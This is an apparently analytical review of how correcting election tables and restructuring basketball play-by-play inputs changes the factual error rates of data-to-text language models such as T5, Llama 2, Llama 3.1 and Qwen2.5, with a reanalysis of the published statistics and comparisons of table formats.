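Many published corrections combine several kinds of repair. For a table about Joseph Haslet's defeats in the 1804 and 1807 elections for governor, the researchers added party names and changed the header "Subject" to "Candidate". Combining repairs is sensible when the aim is an accurate sentence, but to learn which repair mattered, researchers would have to apply them one at a time. The number of versions grows quickly. A table with three separate repairs has eight possible versions, counting the original. The Aberdeen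 team's later basketball study concentrates on rearrangement, which avoids much of this problem.

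## How many errors disappeared when the election tables were corrected

After Sundararajan and colleagues corrected the inputs, their models made 52% to 76% fewer factual errors. Each T5 model had described the same 754 inputs. The team corrected the inputs behind the 210 sentences with factual errors, 124 from T5-base and 86 from T5-large, and ran the models again.

They then picked 40 of the harder input tables to test Llama 2, 21 with general faults such as crowded cells and 19 with faults specific to political tables. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 13-billion-parameter (13B) versions each described every table before and after correction. Chance probably played little part in the changes in T5's results, because T5 used beam search, which builds several of the most probable sentences in parallel and makes no random choices.

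In the table below, the T5 columns cover each model's own failures, and the Llama 2 columns cover the 40 harder inputs. Each cell gives the number of errors before and after correction.

| Category | T5-base | T5-large | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 62 → 20 | 31 → 12 | 23 → 15 | 22 → 5 |
| Name | 13 → 3 | 12 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 0 |
| Number | 12 → 1 | 5 → 0 | 7 → 1 | 6 → 1 |
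| Date | 7 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Context | 13 → 3 | 16 → 4 | 6 → 2 | 4 → 0 |
| Addition | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 7 → 5 |
| Other | 5 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Non-English | 20 → 20 | 21 → 21 | Not listed | Not listed |
| **Total** | 134 → 51 | 95 → 41 | 50 → 24 | 45 → 11 |
| **Reduction** | 62% | 57% | 52% | 76% |

The 13B model's errors before correction add up to 44, but the published total is 45. If the total is 44, the correction reduced the model's errors by 75%.

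The percentages in the bottom row do not compare the models fairly, because those for Llama 2 cover only the 40 harder inputs. On those inputs, correcting the tables cut T5-base's errors from 48 to 26 (46%) and T5-large's from 36 to 17 (53%). Llama 2 7B therefore improved about as much as T5-large, and only Llama 2 13B improved clearly more.

### Which errors disappeared

Errors in names, numbers and dates fell the most. Their combined total dropped from 32 to 5 in T5-base and from 23 to 3 in T5-large, about 85% in each. Word errors fell by 68% in T5-base and 61% in T5-large. They were the most common type before correction, and they made up an even larger share of the remaining errors if the damaged foreign names are excluded.

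The difference makes sense because a model can copy a name or a percentage from a cell, but most word errors are verbs such as "won" and "defeated". To choose the right verb, the model has to compare two candidates' results. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded in their 2022 error analysis that their T5-base model could not do the arithmetic needed to choose between "defeated" and "lost to". For example, Dan Maffei lost an election to Ann Marie Buerkle by 567 votes, but T5-base wrote that he had defeated her. A corrected table gives the model both results, but the model still has to compare them.

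Correcting the tables hardly changed the number of additions Llama 2 made. The 7B model made five before correction and five after, and the 13B model went from seven to five. The added cells alone should have lowered this count slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues had also told the models, "Use only the information mentioned in the input table data". Many of the additions in their published examples are election dates, which Llama 2 could have learned in training, and correcting a table doesn't stop a model from using such information. The T5 models made only two additions each before correction, probably because their training on ToTTo led them to write short sentences about the highlighted cells.

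### The non-English errors as an accidental control

T5-base damaged 20 foreign names and T5-large damaged 21, and the counts were the same after correction. Sanetomi Sanjō, for example, became "Sanj Sanetomi".

T5 dropped letters such as the Polish "ł" and the Japanese "ō", which correcting a table could not have prevented. The likely cause is T5's vocabulary, the fixed list of 32,000 word pieces with which it reads and writes. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, its developers built this list from English, German, French and Romanian text, and the model can process only a fixed set of languages. Those four languages do not use the letters that T5 dropped.

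The 2022 analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared four T5 models on the same 754 inputs. The largest had almost 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, but each made between 19 and 22 of these errors. Sundararajan and colleagues blamed T5's tokenization, the step that splits text into vocabulary pieces. Llama 2, which has a different vocabulary, wrote Sanjō's name correctly.

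The non-English errors therefore act as an accidental control, because correcting the tables should not affect them. If they had fallen along with the rest, something other than the tables, such as more lenient marking, would probably have contributed. Their stability is only mildly reassuring, because a missing letter leaves annotators little room for judgement. Annotators could have become more lenient about verbs or misleading context without changing the number of non-English errors.

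Sundararajan and colleagues may not have recounted the non-English errors after the correction. They report marking 169 T5 sentences after correction, 41 fewer than the 210 they had corrected, and 41 is also the total number of non-English errors. The match may be a coincidence, but they could have carried these errors over from the first count. They did check at least one case, because they report that both T5 models still wrote "Sanj Sanetomi" after the correction.

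Leaving out the non-English errors changes the T5 results considerably:

| Model | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 114 | 31 | 73% |
| T5-large | 74 | 20 | 73% |

Someone deciding whether to publish the sentences needs the original figures of 62% and 57%, because a misspelled name is still a mistake. The 73% figure is better for judging how well the corrections worked on errors that a better table might have prevented. It also removes the apparent difference between the two models, which arose because non-English errors made up a larger share of T5-large's total.

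After correction, 26 of T5-base's 31 remaining errors were in the 40 harder inputs, which had contained 48 of its 114 errors before correction. On its other inputs, errors fell from 66 to 5, a reduction of 92%. This suggests that correcting the table nearly solves the problem in simple cases. But the researchers do not explain how they decided which inputs were harder. If they chose some of them because T5-base still made errors after correction, that choice would itself concentrate the remaining errors there.

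### Whole texts and omissions

Sundararajan and colleagues also counted whole texts for the 40 harder inputs. The number of texts with factual errors follows from their figures by subtraction. Each cell again gives the counts before and after correction.

| Model | Factual errors | Omissions but no factual errors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 40 → 22 | 0 → 6 | 0 → 12 |
| T5-large | 34 → 16 | 3 → 8 | 3 → 16 |
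| Llama 2 7B | 36 → 19 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 31 → 9 | 4 → 8 | 5 → 23 |

Even the best result looks less impressive by this measure. The 13B model made 76% fewer errors, but 9 of its 40 texts still contained at least one, and another 8 left out part of the input. Slightly more than half of its texts had neither problem, compared with fewer than a third of T5-base's sentences.

Some of the improvement came with a loss of completeness. Across the four models, the number of texts with factual errors fell by 75, while the number with only omissions rose by 17 and the number with neither problem rose by 58. In net terms, nearly a quarter of the texts that lost their factual errors ended up incomplete, and for T5-base a third did. The researchers did not publish what happened to each text, so these figures do not show how many complete texts became incomplete or the reverse.

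One example comes from the 2010 Republican primary for a US Senate seat in California, in which Carly Fiorina beat four other candidates. The original input lacked some of the vote shares. Llama 2 13B covered four of the five candidates but gave Tom Campbell 20.3% and Al Ramirez 4.0%, when they had received 21.7% and 1.8%. When the corrected input included every share, the model no longer gave either false figure, but it also left out every candidate except Fiorina, writing only that she had won the most votes, with 56.4%.

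The researchers noticed omissions mainly when a corrected table was complex or had several columns for more than two records. They suggest that the T5 models learned to omit content during their training on ToTTo, and they planned to study the cause further. The counting method may also have contributed. Most corrections add cells, so the same sentence could count as complete before the correction and incomplete after it. But the count excludes omissions from texts that also contain a factual error, so the full number of incomplete texts is probably higher.

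### Changes in the Llama 2 prompts

The most obvious problem with the Llama 2 results is that the prompts changed along with the tables. Many of the prompts for corrected tables include an instruction for finding the winner, which targets the verbs behind most word errors. The 13B model made 34 fewer errors with the corrected tables, including 17 fewer word errors. If its word errors had fallen by only 35%, as the 7B model's did, its total errors would have fallen by about 55%. Up to about 20 percentage points of its overall reduction therefore depend on an unusually large improvement in the one category that the prompts directly addressed.

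The prompt is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The 7B model also received tailored prompts, yet it made only eight fewer word errors. The T5 models received no prompt, and their errors on the same 40 inputs fell by 46% and 53%, so errors can evidently fall by about half without better instructions. The 13B model's additional gain could come from the prompt, the model's size, or a larger model's ability to use the prompt.

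In at least one case, the researchers also revised the prompt after seeing the output. Both Llama 2 models added unsupported details after Sanjō's table was corrected, and these details disappeared with the new prompt. Revising the prompt is a sensible way to get an accurate sentence, but it biases a comparison if the original table does not get the same number of attempts. It may also have lowered the count of additions after correction.

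Testing each model on the old and new tables, each with the old and new prompts, would separate the effect of the table from that of the prompt. Results for the old table with the new prompt would show the effect of the prompt alone. Using one general instruction that suits both tables would be simpler still.

### Testing only the sentences that had failed

The T5 experiment includes only sentences with factual errors. The error count on such a sample can fall much further than it can rise, so almost any change to the input could appear to help.

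Simply asking a model again is unlikely to have much effect. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small language models by telling them that their previous answer was wrong and asking for another. Accuracy rose by an average of only 2.45%. But correcting a table also changes the text the model reads, and even harmless changes can alter its answers.

*FREB-TQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions about tables, gives an idea of the size of this effect. After one change to the arrangement of the rows, Llama 2's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points, and 16.5% of its answers switched between right and wrong, which implies that about 10% went from right to wrong and 6.5% from wrong to right. Since 37% of its answers were originally wrong, the change fixed about 18% of the wrong ones. Researchers who reran only the failures would have reported about 18% fewer errors, even though the change made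 the model less accurate overall. Across the six systems compared, the share of wrong answers fixed ranges from 11% to 24%.

Answering questions is a different task from describing a table, so these figures are only a rough guide to the election study. If they carry over, between a tenth and a quarter of T5's errors might have disappeared after any rearrangement. That is well below the observed 73%, so the repairs themselves probably account for most of the reduction. Newer systems are also sensitive to rearrangement. *The Power of Order* (2026) describes a search for the most harmful ways to reorder a table without changing its meaning, and the resulting tables consistently worsened the answers of models from several families.

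This selection also meant that the researchers did not rerun the 630 sentences T5-base wrote without factual errors, so we don't know whether correcting their inputs would have introduced new errors. If it had added one error to each of 5% of these sentences, or about 32 errors in all, T5-base's total would have fallen from 134 to about 83, a reduction of 38% instead of 62%. The actual number of new errors could be much smaller, since many of the 630 inputs may have needed no correction.

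This problem affects the Llama 2 results less. The researchers chose the 40 inputs because T5-base had made an error on every one. Llama 2 13B had described nine of them without a factual error, so it could have made new errors on those nine after the tables were corrected. In their later basketball study, Sundararajan and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling games according to the final margin and running every game in every layout.

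### Removed content and unblinded marking

Corrections that removed content, such as those to the Senate and House tables, may also have lowered the totals. The researchers do not report how many corrections removed content or how long the texts were before and after, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is probably limited, since many of the other corrections added cells or clarified headers.

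The marking also missed an error in the House example. With the shortened table, T5-large and Llama 2 13B both wrote that the House had 435 members in the 65th Congress, and Llama 2 13B added that the list ranked them by seniority. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the errors in both texts as fixed. But the table's title refers to the 67th Congress, so both texts still give the wrong number for the Congress.

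The paper does not report hiding from the main annotator which version of the table had produced each text. An annotator who expects the corrected tables to work may read the new sentences less critically, particularly when deciding whether a phrase is misleading. Sadi and colleagues took more precautions in a 2026 experiment on repairing wrong facts in models' answers. Two annotators scored the answers without knowing which had been repaired, and the researchers checked that the repaired answers had not simply become shorter.

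Even if the annotator was moderately more lenient after the election tables were corrected, most of the drop in errors would remain. If the annotator found 85% of T5-base's errors before correction but only 70% afterwards, the true number of errors, leaving aside the non-English ones, would have fallen from about 134 to 44. That is a reduction of 67% instead of 73%.

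## Where correction failed: complex, long and partly corrected tables

Correcting the input fixed some faults far more reliably than others. Sundararajan and colleagues report the outcome for each type of input problem, partly in counts and partly in words:

| Input problem | T5-base | T5-large | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cells | Fixed all errors | Fixed all errors | Added a detail in one text | Fixed all errors |
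| Crowded cells | Fixed over 60% of errors | Fixed over 90% | Fixed over 60% | Fixed over 90% |
| Unclear headers and meanings | Fixed 3 of 8 texts | Fixed 3 of 8 | Fixed 4 of 8 | Fixed 5 of 8 |
| Lists of candidates | Wrong winner in 5 of 11 texts | Wrong winner in 5 of 11 | Errors in 8 of 11 | Errors in 2 |
| Results in sentence form | Fixed none | Left out the disputed content in one text | Partly fixed | Partly fixed |
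| Long tables | Weakest results | Fixed simple tables | Fixed simple tables | Fixed simple tables |

Missing cells were the easiest fault to repair, since the model only had to copy the added fact. The counts for headers and candidate lists are too small for fine comparisons, because one text changes a result by about ten percentage points. The T5 entries for candidate lists cover only texts that named the wrong winner, so they may leave out other errors.

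Headers and candidate lists, the two problems specific to politics, made up 19 of the 40 harder inputs. After correction, Llama 2 7B still made errors in 19 texts and the 13B model in 9. The two problems may account for as many as 12 of the 7B model's 19 texts and 5 of the 13B model's 9.

Sometimes correcting a table replaced one error with another. After the "±" header in the Cardiff by-election table was spelled out, T5-large no longer gave the Liberal Democrats' change in support as their vote share. Instead, it wrote that they had "lost by 11.5%", which presents a fall in support as a margin of defeat.

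### South Dakota, 1914

The South Dakota row of the 1914 Senate table gave the result in sentences and also listed both candidates, with their parties and vote shares, in one cell. The researchers split that cell to give the Democrat Edwin Johnson (48.32%) and the Republican Charles Burke (44.47%) a row each. They kept the sentences and copied them into both rows, along with the name of the sitting senator, Coe Crawford.

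Before and after the correction, T5-base wrote the same sentence, in which Crawford, a Republican, lost renomination to Johnson, a Democrat. Parties choose their own nominees, so Johnson could not have beaten Crawford for the Republican nomination. T5-large also repeated its original sentence, in which Crawford lost his bid for the seat to Johnson.

The correction partly improved Llama 2 7B's output. With the original input, the model had invented a candidate, Charles H. Dunnigan, with 47.56% of the vote. With the corrected input, it no longer mentioned Dunnigan but still wrote that Crawford had lost renomination to Johnson. Only the 13B model separated the two events, writing that Crawford lost renomination and Johnson won election, but it added a date that was not in the input.

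Splitting the cell helped with names and figures but not with the meaning of the sentences. It may have reinforced the misreading, because the corrected table puts "Incumbent lost renomination" in the same row as Johnson's name, but three of the models had already made that mistake before the correction. Separate columns for the Republican primary and the general election would be a fuller repair, but anyone filling in the primary column would have to add their own inference that the winner was Burke, the Republican candidate.

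### The list of 435 House members

Given the full seniority list, Llama 2 13B broke off after "The table below lists the 100", and the 7B model produced a long stretch of garbage. T5-large described the 435th member as having joined the House after the Congress began, a detail that probably came from the table's last sub-heading.

The researchers cut the list to 20 rows and also withheld the sub-headings from the models. The outputs of T5-large and the 13B model then gave the size of the House but named none of its members. The figure of 435 could have come from the last rank in the list or from the models' training data.

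Shortening a table this way changes the task, because a model that can describe 20 rows may still be unable to find the same facts among 435. The correction also removed two suspected causes, the length and the nested headings, at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing a version with all 435 rows and no nested headings would show whether length alone was enough to cause the failure.

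The correction may have missed an error. In both printed versions of the table, the row for Adam Wyant has "PA-22" in the party column and "WI-1", another member's district, in the district column. The error may be only in the illustration, but if the models received it too, the corrected table was still wrong.

### Tables named after the loser

Several of the candidate lists come from Wikipedia pages about people who lost. The correction worked in the simplest one, Ling Ling Chang's race against Josh Newman. Once the input included both candidates' parties and vote shares, both T5 models wrote that Newman had won by 50.4% to 49.6%. Chang's name was still in the title, so a loser's name there is not enough to cause the error.

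Chuck DeVore's table was harder. He finished third, with 19.3% of the vote, in the California primary that Carly Fiorina won. From the original input, T5-base wrote that he had defeated Tom Campbell with 56.4%, which was Fiorina's share. After the correction, the model gave the right percentage for each of his four rivals but still wrote that he had defeated them all. T5-large wrote that all four had defeated him, although Al Ramirez and Tim Kalemkarian had finished behind him with 1.8% and 0.8%.

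With the original table, Llama 2 7B's output contained made-up vote shares for Campbell and Ramirez and stated that Kalemkarian had not run. With the corrected table, its output listed all five candidates accurately and named Fiorina as the winner. The added cells improved the figures in every model's output, but the T5 models still failed to rank the candidates.

Joseph Haslet lost two elections for governor, to Nathaniel Mitchell in 1804 and to George Truitt in 1807, both by 48% to 52%. Given the original table, both T5 models wrote that Haslet won in 1804. Given the corrected table, they wrote that he won both elections. Llama 2 13B wrote that he won both when given the original table. With the corrected table, it still gave him as the winner in 1804 but correctly gave Truitt as the winner in 1807. The two rows have identical headers and percentages, so the layout doesn't explain why the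 model got one election right and the other wrong.

The Haslet correction was also light. It left two "Party" columns and two "% Votes" columns, one of each for Haslet and one of each for his opponent, so 48% and 52% have the same label in the flattened string. The researchers suggest that T5 follows patterns it learned from ToTTo, which is plausible, but the duplicate headers are another possible cause.

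For the table of Japanese prime ministers by lifespan, the error disappeared from both Llama 2 texts, but neither identified Sanetomi Sanjō as the shortest-lived. They gave his time in office and his age at death without comparing him with anyone. The T5 models repeated their error, which can hardly be attributed entirely to them because their input still included no other lifespan to compare with his.

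### What a residual error can mean

An error that remains after correction has at least three possible explanations. The model may be misreading a table that is now adequate. Another fault may remain in the input, as with Haslet's duplicate headers. Or the correction may have introduced a new fault, for example by placing a sentence about Crawford beside Johnson's name.

When a model still answers wrongly from a corrected table, one way to narrow down the cause is to test whether any method can get the right answer from that table. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 154 tables that people had repaired, with a question about each. The models were right 29% to 68% of the time when they answered directly, and 93% to 98% of the time when they could write and run code. GPT-5 Mini rose from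 37.0% to 97.4%.

The repaired tables therefore contained the information needed to answer the questions, and most of the wrong direct answers came from how the models processed the tables. Many questions required averages or counts over many rows, where code helps most, and the coding versions also had several turns to work.

Llama 2 7B described DeVore's race accurately from the corrected election table, so that input was sufficient, and T5's remaining errors suggest a problem with T5 itself. But a table that is sufficient for one model can still lead to errors in another, so T5 might have described the race correctly from a plainer layout, such as one with a column for each candidate's finishing position. No model wrote that Sanjō was the shortest-lived, which is consistent with the input lacking the information needed to say so.

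### When two faults interact

Correcting one fault can appear useless because a second fault still blocks the right answer. Suppose Roy beat Lee by 55% to 45%. The input leaves out Roy's share, and the header over the vote shares is "±", which suggests a change since the last election. Suppose also that the model names Lee, the first candidate listed, whenever it cannot tell who won:

| Roy's 55% | Header | What the model writes |
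|---|---|---|
| Missing | ± | Lee won |
| Included | ± | Lee won |
| Missing | % of votes | Lee won |
| Included | % of votes | Roy won |

Neither repair helps alone, because the model still treats both figures as changes in support if only Roy's share is added, and Lee's is still the only figure if only the header is renamed. Someone who tried each repair separately would conclude that neither fault mattered and would blame the model.

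Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, measure this kind of dependence with a formula for repairs that have two parts:

I = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

R is the score after a given combination of repairs. If a correct sentence scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the election example gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A positive value means each repair raises the score more when the other is also in place. If either repair alone had been enough, the result would have been 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and testing each fault separately would have made each look like the whole cause.

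Ye and Hu studied repairs that language models proposed for faulty databases and traffic simulations. For each repair, the model had to select the right records and change their values by the right amount. In 17 of 108 database repairs, correcting only the amount made the outcome worse. In all 17, the model had selected records that needed no repair, and changing them by the correct amount, which was often larger, did more damage. In six of 114 traffic repairs, correcting only the selection or only the amount did harm, while correcting both helped. These results show that a partial correction can be worse than none, though the tasks did not involve describing tables.

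If two faults are independent, correcting both should improve results by the sum of the improvements from correcting each alone. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, compared the combined improvement with this sum and found that wrong category labels and differences in text-recognition software were close to independent.

### How many versions a full test needs

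Each fault can be present or corrected, so a table with k faults has 2ᵏ versions. Five faults give 32 versions and ten give 1,024. If each of the 40 harder election inputs had three faults, a full test would produce 320 texts per model for people to mark, compared with 80 for a before-and-after comparison.

A smaller design corrects the faults one at a time in the original table, then restores them one at a time in the fully corrected table. With k faults, where k is at least three, this takes 2k + 2 versions of the table, or 12 for five faults. In the case of Roy and Lee, restoring either fault would bring the error back, which would show that both repairs were necessary. The design can miss more complicated patterns, such as a table in which either of two pairs of repairs would remove the error.

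Testing every single repair and every pair would find such pairs. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) took this approach to faulty messages between AI agents in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*. In 38 cases, success required replacing two messages together, and trying one replacement at a time found none of those repairs. With ten candidate messages, testing the original, all single replacements and all pairs takes 56 runs. They roughly halved the average number of runs by ruling out pairs that could not jointly have affected the result. Tables allow a similar shortcut, since a crowded cell for Alaska is unlikely to affect a sentence about Virginia.

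### Tables with no single correct version

Counting versions assumes that each fault has one right correction. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of error. A rule can reverse some errors, for example by removing a stray percent sign. Others leave a few possible values, as when a cell gives a range of years instead of a film's release year. For the rest, the table lacks the information needed to recover the value.

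The crowded Alaska cell belongs to the first group, because splitting it requires no new facts. The winner of Crawford's primary, probably Burke, belongs to the second. Some disagreements are not errors. One of Yang and colleagues' datasets combines film records from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, which can list different running times for the same film, and its reference version uses one source's figure. Similarly, the No share in the Minnesota referendum depends on whether blank ballots count.

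Reference tables can also be wrong. In a dataset of medical articles, Yang and colleagues found a corrected journal identification number that matched the official record but was not counted as correct, because a spreadsheet had garbled the number in the reference table.

Zhang and colleagues drop the whole row when a value cannot be recovered. That can be reasonable for calculating an average but is risky for writing a description. Without Newman's row, Chang would be the only candidate left in her table, and a model could easily take her for the winner.

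### The cost of correcting by hand

Sundararajan and colleagues did not extend their corrections to ToTTo's training tables, because handling so many different headers and titles would have taken too long. Zhang and colleagues' repair of 154 tables shows how laborious correction can be. Two annotators examined each table independently, and a third person checked their work and settled disagreements. They found 1,162 rows with relevant errors, an average of about 7.5 per table.

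Language models could take over some of this work, but they would have to repair errors as well as find them. When Zhang and colleagues marked the errors and left the repairs to the models, accuracy with code was between 34% and 58%, compared with 93% to 98% for the same models when the repairs had already been made.

Models may also repair a table from memory. Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to replace each range of years with the film's release year, and it was right for 91% of real films. When they gave the films invented titles and left the ranges unchanged, it was right for 18%, although choosing the middle year would have been right in 167 of 190 cases. A model that is good at correcting tables about famous elections may therefore do much worse with obscure local ones.

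## Changing the layout of the input: basketball summaries

In their 2025 study *Input Matters*, Sundararajan and colleagues gave two models data from the same basketball games in three layouts. They no longer repaired tables one at a time in response to errors they had already seen.

The games come from the NBA, the main North American professional league. The input is the play-by-play log, which records every shot, foul, rebound and substitution and has more than 450 entries per game.

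### One play in three layouts

The raw layout is close to the log that the statistics website Basketball Reference publishes, with a column of short descriptions for each team. The row layout is a table with one row per play and 13 columns. The third layout is JSON, a text format in which labelled fields can contain other labelled fields. For example, the running score becomes `"cumulative": {"LAL": 127, "ATL": 125}`.

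On their project page, Sundararajan and colleagues show one play in all three layouts. LeBron James of the Los Angeles Lakers made a three-pointer against the Atlanta Hawks with 2:13 left in the first overtime:

| Fact | Raw log | Row layout | Location in the nested JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Not in this entry | "OT1" under "Period" | time → period |
| Player | "L. James", inside the description | "LeBron James" under "Primary Player" | play_details → players → primary_player |
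| Type of shot | Inside the description | "Jump Shot" under "Action Type" | play_details → event → action |
| Distance | Inside the description | 25 under "Distance (ft)" | play_details → event → distance |
| Points | 3.0 | "LAL: 3" under "Current Points Scored" | score → points_scored |
| Score after the play | 127–125 under "Score" | 127 and 125 in two columns | score → cumulative |

The raw description, "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft", is a non-atomic cell like those in the election tables. To find the period, a model has to look back to an earlier entry that marks the start of overtime. One column in the raw log also has no header, as a 2026 poster by Sundararajan and colleagues shows, so the model has to work out that 3.0 means points.

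### Error rates in the three layouts

The researchers used games from December 2024 and January 2025. Both models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, came out before that season, so they could not have learned the results in training. To include both close games and routs, the researchers divided the games into four groups by final margin (up to 3 points, 4 to 9, 10 to 19, and 20 or more) and sampled at random within each group. Each model summarized each of the 30 sampled games in all three layouts, and the researchers marked 3,312 errors in the resulting 180 summaries.

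The table gives the average number of errors per 100 words, with the reduction from the raw layout in brackets:

| Layout | Approximate length in tokens | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| One row per play | 28,000 | 3.20 (55%) | 2.92 (52%) |
| Nested JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 (69%) | 2.14 (65%) |

For Llama with JSON, the reduction is (7.05 − 2.17) / 7.05, or 69%. Changing the raw log to rows produced about four-fifths of each model's improvement, and changing the rows to JSON produced the rest.

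For both models, every summary written from JSON had a lower error rate than every summary written from the raw log. Llama's worst JSON summary had 3.64 errors per 100 words, while its best raw-log summary had 5.32. For Qwen, the figures were 4.09 and 4.95.

Even so, no layout produced text that a newspaper could print unchecked, and all 180 summaries contained errors. At the JSON rates, a summary of 450 to 500 words would contain about ten errors, including unsupported opinions, compared with roughly 30 from the raw log. At the lowest rate, 1.06 errors per 100 words, it would contain about five.

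The overtime period of the Lakers game illustrates the improvement. Given the raw log, Llama wrote that Anthony Davis had added "a dunk and a layup" to tie the game at 130–129, although that score is not a tie. Davis had actually tied the game at 123 with a free throw. Given the JSON input, Llama described the same overtime without errors.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. Given the row layout, Qwen wrote that Trae Young had tied the game with a layup, and the annotator marked this as wrong because the log records a jump shot. But the log also lists the distance as two feet, and many reporters would call a shot from that distance a layup.

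### What the analysis of variance measures

Some games are harder to summarise than others. Both models described every game in every layout, so a repeated-measures analysis can account for these differences by comparing results for the same game across layouts. It then tests whether the gaps between layouts are larger than the remaining variation would likely produce. They were far larger (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷).

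In follow-up comparisons, the models differed significantly only on the raw log, where Llama made about one more error per 100 words than Qwen. With rows or JSON, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A publisher choosing between these two models would therefore gain more from restructuring the log than from switching models.

Sundararajan and colleagues also write that input structure accounts for over 80% of the variance in error rates. Their figure of 0.813 is a partial eta squared, which has a narrower meaning:

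partial η² = SS(layout) / [SS(layout) + SS(error)]

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation that adds up squared distances from an average. The denominator leaves out variation due to the model and to the combination of model and layout. The share of total variance is ordinary eta squared, which includes them:

η² = SS(layout) / SS(total)

The published means and standard deviations give sums of squares of about 645 for layout, 9 for the model, 8 for their interaction and 148 for error. Partial eta squared is therefore 645 / (645 + 148), or 0.813, and the share of total variance is 645 / 810, or just under 0.80. The two values are close only because the choice of model made little difference.

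The error term of 148 includes all the variation among summaries written by the same model from the same layout, even differences between games. A repeated-measures analysis should have removed those differences, so the published figures appear to come from an analysis that treated the 180 summaries as unrelated. This choice can greatly change the effect size. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives an example in which the same two averages produce a partial eta squared of 0.26 for unrelated groups and 0.71 for paired measurements. The basketball conclusion holds either way, because the raw and JSON error rates do not overlap for either model.

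The share of variance explained by layout also depends on which layouts the researchers compared. Without the raw log, layout would account for only about 27% of the variance in this study. The number of errors avoided per 100 words is easier to interpret, and adding or dropping a third layout does not change it.

### Whether only the layout changed

The step from raw log to rows changed how players were named as well as how the facts were arranged. The raw log gives players' initials and surnames, while the other two layouts spell out their first names. The researchers think the initials caused some of the errors. In a game between the Cleveland Cavaliers and the Houston Rockets, Qwen credited three-pointers by Fred VanVleet and Cam Whitmore to Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood, neither of whom played in the NBA that season. Both wrong names start with the right initial, which suggests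 that the model was guessing at the full names.

Averaged over the two models, errors fell by 4.39 per 100 words from raw log to JSON. The sums of squares in the paper's separate analyses of each error category imply that name errors fell by at most 0.88 and context errors, which include players who weren't in the game, by at most 0.52. Full names can therefore explain no more than about a third of the drop, unless they also prevented other kinds of error, such as wrong scores.

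The row and JSON layouts also give most facts twice, because they keep the full description of each play alongside the separate fields. They state the period for every play too. Any of these additions might reduce errors even if the facts stayed in the same order.

The differences between the prompts are a smaller concern. The researchers adapted the wording to each layout after several trials, but they state that only the first paragraph, which describes the input, differed in the final prompts. Every prompt asked for a 450-word report built around the most significant moments of each quarter. The researchers don't say how many trials each layout received.

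Comparing rows with JSON is a cleaner test of layout, because both use full names and separate the same facts into fields. Llama made 32% fewer errors with JSON than with rows, and Qwen made 27% fewer. To find out what caused the larger change, from the raw log to rows, researchers could spell out only the names in the raw log. If most of the errors remained, the crowded descriptions would be the likelier cause.

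JSON was the longest input, with five to six times as many tokens as the raw log, but it produced the fewest errors. Very long tables were among the hardest to describe in the election experiments, but their length came from additional records, whereas the extra length of the JSON comes mostly from labels and repeated facts about the same plays.

Those repeated labels may explain the improvement. *TABQAWORLD* (2026), a study of questions about tables, reports slightly higher accuracy with JSON than with two formats that give the column names only once, at the top. It suggests this is because a header far above a row is harder to use. But JSON did worse on calculations that had to follow the order of several rows, and such calculations are also common in a basketball game.

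Extra labels don't always help. *MapTab* (2026), a benchmark that combines maps with tables, found that CSV, which separates values with commas, matched JSON's performance while using less than half the tokens. The paper had predicted that JSON would improve understanding.

### Table formats with newer models

The Aberdeen researchers tested only two models, both from 2024. Format had a smaller effect in most later comparisons, and the best format varied from one comparison to another.

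Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about 1,089 artificial tables. They kept the prompt template constant and wrote each table in six formats, none of them JSON. Accuracy was between 80.8% and 81.3% for five of the formats. It was 77.7% for LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers, partly because LaTeX led to more unusable answers. On real tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports, LaTeX ranked second. The formats may have scored similarly partly because the researchers kept a question only if two small models had both given the expected answer, which probably removed many of the cases where format would matter.

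JSON is the worst choice in some settings. *TQA-Bench* (2024) reports that it gave the lowest accuracy for almost every model on questions that drew on several tables. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had 11 models write database queries from descriptions in four formats and found no significant difference overall. But Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was 71% with Markdown, a simple plain-text format, and 51% with JSON. The gap between the best and worst format was 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points for the three strongest models and 9.8 to 20.1 points for the five open models.

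Models also differ in whether they do better with Markdown or HTML, the language of web pages. According to *TeleTables* (2026), HTML worked best for most models on telecommunications tables, but Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that HTML was better for 7 of 11 AI agents, usually by a modest margin, while Claude Opus 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

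These studies mostly score final answers, which can be right even if the model misquotes the table while reaching them. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* is closer to the basketball study because it counts misquotations and omissions. For Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model, 14.0% of responses contained at least one such error when the table was in JSON, 14.3% in Markdown and 17.5% in CSV. The researchers conclude that the problem is general and not caused by any particular format.

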